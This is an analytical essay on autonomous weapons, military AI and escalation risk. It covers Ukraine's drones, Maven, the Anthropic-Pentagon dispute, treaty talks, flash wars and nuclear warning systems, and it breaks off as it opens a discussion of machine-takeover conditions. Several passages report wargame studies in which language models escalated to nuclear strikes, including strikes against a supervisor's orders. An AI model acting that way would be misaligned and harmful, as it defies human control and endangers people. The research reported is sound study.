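Some people overrode a correct warning from a computer, and others relied on a check that the computer was not making. Neither failure required a machine to decide anything. The commanders had the authority to stop the strike, and somebody in the organization knew enough to justify stopping it, but that knowledge never reached the commanders. The organization had years to correct the record, so a longer review on the day would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent photograph.

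### A forecast from 2005

In a 2005 report that Singer cites, Joint Forces Command predicted that autonomous robots would be normal on the battlefield within 20 years, or by 2025.

The answer depends on what "autonomous" means. Robots were common, and thousands of drones could finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, but robots that chose their own targets were not yet normal. Ukraine had found a few drones of one such type, the Russian V2U, and some of those had modems that could have connected them to an operator. In August 2026, Meduza described machine vision as widespread only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. In November, Gulf News reported that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use.

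The forecast was less accurate about land warfare. Both sides in Ukraine use ground robots mainly to carry supplies, because drones make the roads near the front too dangerous for drivers. Soldiers still have to occupy the ground even after well-publicized assaults by robots alone, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*.

If the report meant robots that choose their own targets, the forecast was wrong in 2025. It may turn out to be only a few years early, which would make it more accurate than the goals the US Senate committee set in 2000 for unmanned aircraft and vehicles.

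### Whether anyone has taken a task back

There is no clear case in the wars since 2022 of an armed force permanently taking a task back from a machine, but these wars provide some partial tests of whether delegation is hard to reverse.

The school strike gave the US military a strong reason to pull back. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command and Palantir instead made dozens of changes to Maven. The software now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened the procedures for refreshing targets before a strike, so both people and software now do more checking. These changes might well have saved the school. They also give staff more reason to expect Maven to catch outdated records, although Maven still cannot correct the main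 database.

Staff cuts are another obstacle. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian deaths from ten people to one, and it later refilled only a handful of the posts. For targeting as a whole, if 20 people with Maven really do the work of 2,000, a commander who went back to the old method would need a hundred times as many trained staff to keep the same pace.

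Replacing a single AI model has been difficult too. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on its use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he could not simply turn on other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work. The Pentagon was looking for another company's model rather than planning to have analysts do the job by hand.

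Some forces have refused autonomy or limited it from the start. France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons for its own forces, though it permits "partially autonomous" ones. In Zaporizhzhia, people still pilot the drones that intercept Russian drones. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage. Residents of Zaporizhzhia also put plastic covers by their propane tanks to confuse the drones. According to the same Military Times article, Maven is roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects.

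Matviyuk's restraint supports the sceptics, but it may end once the software stops missing things. The French ban could remain in place even if the software improves, because it is a policy.

Fedorov expects no such restraint. He told The Washington Post, in an interview carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, that once the first fully autonomous robots were in use, the change would be practically inevitable and irreversible. He is starting a military technology company, so he has a financial interest as well as a national one. The change looks technically reversible, since a Russian technician could presumably put a modem back into a V2U without much trouble. But that would make the drone easier to stop, so Russia has little reason to do it as long as Ukraine keeps jamming.

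## Does rivalry between states defeat restraint?

Ukraine is testing weapons that choose their own targets while it fights Russia, which already has some. If armies must always match their rivals' weapons, it matters little whether any one government wants to keep people in charge. Vinge thought competition made the singularity unstoppable for a similar reason.

### Two armies and four outcomes

Suppose two rival states each choose between keeping people in charge of their weapons and delegating the decisions to machines. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and a higher number is a better result. The other state has the same payoffs.

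| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep people in charge** | 3 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4 | 2 |

A state that delegates gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps people in charge, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also delegates. So delegating is always the better choice, and both states end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a state that fully believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own.

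Now suppose that accidents with the machines cut the lone delegator's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Against a rival that keeps people in charge, restraint is now better, by 3 to 2.5. Against a rival that delegates, delegating is still better, by 2 to 1. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If p is the chance that the rival keeps people in charge, restraint is the better choice when

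3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

which works out as p > 2/3. Two governments that both want restraint may therefore still delegate, if each is only 60% sure of the other.

Oddly, accidents in the second game lower a lone delegator's score by 1.5 but lower neither score when both states delegate. If they lowered scores by 1.5 in both cases, two delegators would get only 0.5 each. A state would then do better to keep people in charge whatever its rival did, so trust would not matter. For trust to matter, accidents have to hurt a lone delegator more. That could happen if neutral countries blamed the only state with robot weapons for shooting down an airliner, but blamed nobody in particular once both sides had them.

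The payoffs depend on the task and on who gets hurt. Homing software made Ukrainian drones several times more likely to hit their targets, so a side that refused it would lose a great deal. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people on the enemy's side, which probably did Russia little harm. The Patriot batteries killed allied airmen, and the US Army had to answer for it. Accidents seem to restrain a government mainly when they kill its own people or people whose goodwill it needs. The first game is probably a fair description of small drones under heavy jamming, but a poor one of air defence where many friendly aircraft are flying.

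Governments also act on the payoffs they expect. Paul Lushenko of Cornell University, quoted in The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*, says leaders of the major powers largely think whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world. A leader who believes this would put the lone delegator's payoff far above 4 and would still delegate after a few accidents.

### Checking what a rival has done

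In the second game, a government that could verify its rival's restraint would have no reason to delegate. But autonomy is hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, whereas the Altius drone looks the same whether or not an operator has to approve its attacks. Even an inspector who read all of a drone's software could not know what software the army would load the following week.

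Some rules would be easier to check, such as a treaty requirement that drones have a working link to an operator. Nobody can supervise a drone that has no radio or cable, and wreckage could provide evidence of a breach. Ukraine took apart later V2Us and found that they had no modem. But this evidence would only be available after somebody had used the weapon.

How much this matters depends on how long cheating stays hidden. Suppose the first game repeats every year, and a state that catches its rival delegating gives up restraint for good. The cheating state gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 1 a year afterwards. Over ten years, cheating benefits a state only if it stays secret for more than five. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, fairly slow detection could be enough to deter both sides from cheating in peacetime. Detection would not help much if a state could save the software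 for the first day of a war and win most of the advantage at once.

### What American rules require

The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 without waiting for its rivals to adopt one. The current text seems to be the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires realistic testing and designs that allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether the use is lawful. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so the weapon can then operate by itself.

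A state can therefore keep a self-imposed rule for years while competing with rivals, but this rule never banned autonomous weapons and required little beyond what a careful commander would have wanted anyway.

The government is now loosening the directive. In his memorandum of 5 June, which set the 90-day deadline for updating it, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. This is the earlier argument from accidents, applied to people on the delegator's own side. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress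 of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

Some senators want to make the rule harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would look like.

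On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems across the services. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### An agreement about nuclear weapons

Rivals have agreed on one limit. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. Both also remain free under its wording to let software detect an attack or advise on a reply.

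The two governments probably found this agreement easy to accept because neither would gain much by breaking it. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can still strike back after an attack, so it does not need a machine to answer within seconds. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it. Each side therefore does better to keep people in charge, whatever the other does. The agreement is good evidence that rivalry does not always force states to delegate decisions to machines, but weak evidence that the same governments would accept limits on weapons they expect to need. The Senate bill would also bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

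### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

Most governments say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Many of the 163 would give up nothing by accepting restraint, because they have no such weapons and no prospect of making them. The vote is therefore weak evidence about the premise, which concerns states that have these weapons or could make them.

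Three weeks later, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The treaty restricts particular kinds of weapon, and its members decide by consensus, so one government can block all the others. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Early on 21 November, the members instead agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference president told reporters that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

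The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to The Week, American officials think they should not limit their ability to fight a possible major war with China. In October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. It later accepted a two-year process that left the instrument's legal status open, which is a small concession because it can still block the result.

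Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Campaigners blame Russia for most of the obstruction and think it wants more freedom to develop these weapons, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Before the conference, Russia also fought over procedure to stop the European Union from using the event to denounce the war in Ukraine.

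China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position the French researcher de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as calculated ambiguity. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China proposed to prohibit weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn new abilities on their own beyond what people expect. A weapon would apparently need all of these features to count as unacceptable. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China.

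Supporters of a treaty fear indiscriminate attacks and deaths for which no one is responsible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, adds that the weapons are cheap and could spread quickly, making rules harder to agree on later. The supporters include states with serious armed forces. On 22 October, France was one of 50 countries that called human control over the use of force urgent.

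The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and to restrict the rest. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, told Excélsior that rules had become urgent because AI agents had shown they can exceed their authority. The organization regretted the outcome in Geneva and urged governments to find a way to act on the vote of the 163.

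Supporters of a treaty could write one in another forum without the reluctant powers, as a group of states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. It might put pressure on manufacturers and embarrass armies that stayed out. But it would not reassure the United States about China, or Ukraine about Russia.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what an army delegates to machines. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms of use for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

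Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. The Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research on reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, but his objection to autonomous weapons could lapse once the technology improved.

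Trump's order to stop using Claude followed on 27 February, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, set out the official case in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that it wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that the company's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If they did propose that, his worry about a veto was reasonable.

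The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But under the directive, a person who decides to launch a weapon counts as involved, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. Anthropic's restriction applied to weapons that select and engage targets with nobody in the loop, so the two sides could still disagree about what the Pentagon could build.

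The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect now | An injunction blocks this label | This label stands |

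In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She accepted unrebutted evidence that the company could not reach, change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon had it. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also noted that, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

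The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter deployed models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority of the court in Washington thought Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour when training each new version was enough to uphold the designation, since the Pentagon will need new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

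On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

Michael has not changed his position. On 20 November he said that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are broader than the two restrictions that Judge Lin's order describes as the remaining dispute.

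Hegseth and Michael justified the label mainly by asking who should command the armed forces, so the case is only indirect evidence about rivalry between states. It is more direct evidence about rivalry between suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the talks collapsed. A company that holds back alone can expect to lose the business to one that doesn't. It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal kept any weapon under closer human control. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

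### Submarines and blinding lasers

States have tried before to restrain weapons that their rivals also had. In 1930 the leading naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. They restated the rule in 1936, and Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all accepted it. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany then relaxed its orders in stages until its submarines were sinking ships on sight over large areas. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

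The rule was hard to follow because a submarine survives by hiding. If it surfaced to give a warning, the merchant ship could radio its position or open fire, and Britain encouraged its ships to do both. Obeying the rule therefore took away most of a submarine's usefulness as a weapon. Verification was not the problem, since the sinking of a liner was obvious to everyone.

The ban on blinding lasers has held much better. In 1995, members of the same convention that met in Geneva prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had already begun to market such a weapon, and the US military had been working on lasers that could damage eyes. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but reversed its position that September. The agreement has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

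An army that gives up blinding lasers loses little, because it has plenty of other ways to put a soldier out of action. The ban also let it keep the lasers it needed for measuring distances and guiding bombs. A state that cheated alone would have gained hardly anything and would have invited others to blind its own troops, so neither side had to trust the other very much.

A general rule that a person must approve every attack looks more like the submarine rule, because it would remove the reason for having an autonomous drone on a jammed battlefield. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is closer to the laser ban, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid such weapons.

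Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is harder to assess. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times, so armies clearly gain a lot from attacking soldiers from the air. Most of those drones have had human pilots, and the ban would still allow piloted drones. An army with fibre-optic cables or good protection against jamming might therefore give up little by accepting the ban. An army whose pilots were losing their signals every day would give up much more, and would probably want to be exempt just when its enemy most feared that exemption.

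## Could machines escalate a war before people can stop it?

If two opposing armies both let their drones act without human approval, the machines could react to each other faster than people can intervene, and start or widen a war that neither government wanted. Military writers call this a flash war. It can happen even if every machine works as its designers intended.

### How sensible rules can form a loop

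Suppose a ship and a group of drones from two rival navies are patrolling the same strait. The rules in this example are invented.

| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Wind pushes one drone towards the ship | None |
| 1 second | The ship points its targeting radar at the drone | Track anything that comes close |
| 2 seconds | The drone jams the radar and calls in four others | Treat a targeting radar as preparation to fire |
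| 3 seconds | The ship shoots the drone down | Treat jamming by an approaching group as an attack |
| 4 seconds | The other drones attack the ship | Return fire |

An officer could justify every rule in the table, but one who needs 30 seconds to make sense of the drifting drone will understand it 26 seconds after the other drones have attacked.

Whether the fighting grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side replies. Let a be the strength of one side's reply compared with the move it answers, and let b be the same for the other side. Each full exchange then multiplies the intensity of the fighting by

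a × b

If both sides reply with 20% more force than they received, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.44, and after seven exchanges it has grown almost thirteenfold. If one side replies with 20% more force and the other with 30% less, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 0.84, and the fighting fades. So one cautious side can stop the escalation without the other's agreement, though it has to accept being hit harder than it hits back for a while. Real replies come in jumps, from radar to jamming to gunfire, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

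A similar loop could also form between computer networks. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before officials have worked out what happened.

### The flash crash of 2010

Paul Scharre, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, compares a flash war to the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a trading program began to sell 75,000 contracts tracking an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price.

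Other programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. Regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect in their report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes. According to the report's summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), fast-trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading made the market look busy, so the first program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

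The exchange's computers then stopped it. Duffy (2010), who headed the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that a sharp fall within about half a second had triggered an automatic five-second pause. The rebound began with that pause, according to slides from the SEC (2010), one of the regulators. The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling elsewhere. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

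A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nothing similar can halt both sides in a war, and CNAS (2018) warns that battlefields lack such fail-safes. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade. Low prices tend to attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas losses in battle may make a government want either peace or revenge.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trade takes a fraction of a second wherever the traders are, but a missile flying at a kilometre a second needs 100 seconds to reach a ship 100 kilometres away. Distance therefore gives people some time between attacks, except in computer networks and at close range.

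The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless something can halt all sides. This seems too pessimistic, since one side can choose to respond with less force, though it would have to do so while under attack and without knowing whether the enemy would also hold back. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a US-Chinese military hotline for incidents involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Nobody could use a hotline during the four seconds in the strait, but it might help in the next hour, when both governments would be deciding whether to send more ships.

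### From one shot to a war

Small risks add up over repeated encounters between opposing machines, just as they do each time an air-defence system might mistake an airliner for a bomber. If each encounter has a 0.1% chance of unintended fire, the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 independent encounters is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two navies whose drones met three times a day would reach 1,000 encounters in less than a year.

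Encounters may not be independent, because machines often run the same software. Suppose that one software update in 100 causes unintended fire in a tenth of encounters, and the other 99 cause none. The average risk is still 0.1%, but a navy that runs one update for 1,000 encounters has a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance of about 100. If encounters were independent, even five incidents would be very unlikely. The faulty update is probably more dangerous than independent errors, because a government can explain away one stray shot much more easily than a hundred.

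A single shot leads to war only if somebody decides to keep fighting. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, and Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved air strikes but then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft.

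If s is the chance that an unintended shot leads to war, the chance of war over 1,000 independent encounters is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × s)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of war is about 1% when s is 1%, and 39% when s is 50%. In the three historical cases, leaders had hours or days to choose a reply, which probably kept s low. Automated replies would raise s, because hundreds of sailors might already be dead by the time a president heard about the first shot. So the rules for what machines do after a shot may matter more than how often mistakes happen.

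A flash war could also happen even if people made every important decision. In a fictional history by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), the leaders of the United States and China authorize a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

### War games with machines

There has been little real fighting between autonomous systems, so researchers have used games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines in order to show resolve. This is dangerous because giving machines more autonomy also makes it harder for the player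 to hold back later. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. The study was exploratory, and one game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is.

Later researchers let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

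All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions in each simulated fortnight, so this was more than one nuclear attack per game on average. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

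These models are several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

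Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and only 25% of nuclear-level moves led the opponent to de-escalate. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme.

The 95% may be too high. Payne counts every choice above a certain rung of the escalation ladder as nuclear use, but some of those rungs are only threats, so a game in which a player jumped straight to a threat would count too. King's College London, Payne's own university, reports the same figure for threats in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The accident rule also shaped the results. It affected 86% of the games and could only make things worse, while real accidents include missiles that fail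 to launch.

### What a model's choices can show

Researchers have put GPT-5.2 in several different situations, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | Passed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of games |
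| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Passed it in every game |
| Touchent | Board game in which a launch wins at once | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, repeating each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model nearly always avoided nuclear use, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

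In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told models that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent presented the scenario as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

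These results are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on details that should not matter much, so an army that tests a model in one setting can't assume it will behave the same way in another. But they are a poor guide to how often an army using such a model would launch anything, because a real adviser's prompt would probably mention that the enemy can shoot back, and a person would read the answer. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though he added that models already advise human strategists.

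Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They think the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If so, better training could fix much of the problem.

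The games with language models also don't test the speed that makes a flash war possible, because the models took turns and a person could have paused the game between any two turns. The games are more relevant to a slower danger, in which a leader with a few minutes to decide follows aggressive advice.

### Petrov and Perimeter

Leaders have the least time to act in a nuclear crisis. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less.

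In 1983, Stanislav Petrov went against his instructions by dismissing a Soviet computer's warning of five American missiles. He later told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, so we can't know that he prevented a war.

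Petrov used what he knew about the world as well as the satellite data. Suppose that on an ordinary night the chance of a surprise attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. Then about 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, even if the system never misses a real attack. An alarm showing only five missiles is even less likely to be real because, as Petrov observed, a real attack would involve many more. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand. The same alarm would then be about as likely to be true as false, leaving aside the number of missiles. Alarms are therefore more believable in a crisis, when acting on a false one would be most dangerous. Software could do this calculation, but a person has to supply the chance of an attack that night.

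The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Former Soviet officers later described how it worked:

1. Leaders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still reach the military high command.
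4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decided to launch, special rockets would fly over the country and radio the order to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter's designers considered a version without a crew but rejected it. The crew therefore still had to order the launch, but a machine controlled when they received the authority to do so. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

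Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, thought that it made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that the country would strike back even if he died. But this depends on the sensors never mistaking something else for a nuclear attack just as communications fail. Johnson is more worried about software that helps leaders decide, which he argues will be destabilizing because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

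### AI in nuclear warning today

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to spot threats.

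*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are still "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though the Pentagon has made some progress, for example in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that, after a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

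Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one study, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the American process for nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that these fears and forecasts do not show that AI can already find China's hidden missiles. The fears could still do harm, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

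### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Faster analysis could leave a leader more time to think, because the deadline depends on the missile's flight. The leader doesn't have to decide in 90 seconds just because the process can finish that quickly. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Analysts need eight minutes to confirm the warning, and reaching the president and sending out orders together take another ten. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has 18.

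Agahi thinks AI could also make warnings more accurate. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. This would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

The gain could disappear if planners used the six minutes to launch sooner. An officer in Petrov's position might also find it harder to doubt an alarm that an AI had "confirmed", even if the AI had relied only on the same faulty satellite data. Agahi adds that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that the AI may lack.

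How a country uses the extra time depends partly on how safe its missiles are from attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can treat doubtful warnings as false because it could still retaliate if one were real. A country that expects AI to find its missiles has less reason to wait, even if its own software gives it more time.

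## How far are the conditions for a machine takeover met in 2026?

Unlike a flash war, a takeover would require a machine that seeks power. Singer (2009) listed four conditions for a takeover in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, an essay prompted by a new *Terminator* film. He thought that none of them held, though he also warned that year about people leaving the loop.

| Condition | Why Singer thought it was unmet |
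|---|---|
| A drive to survive or gain power | Armies use robots because they can afford to lose them, so a survival instinct would defeat the purpose |
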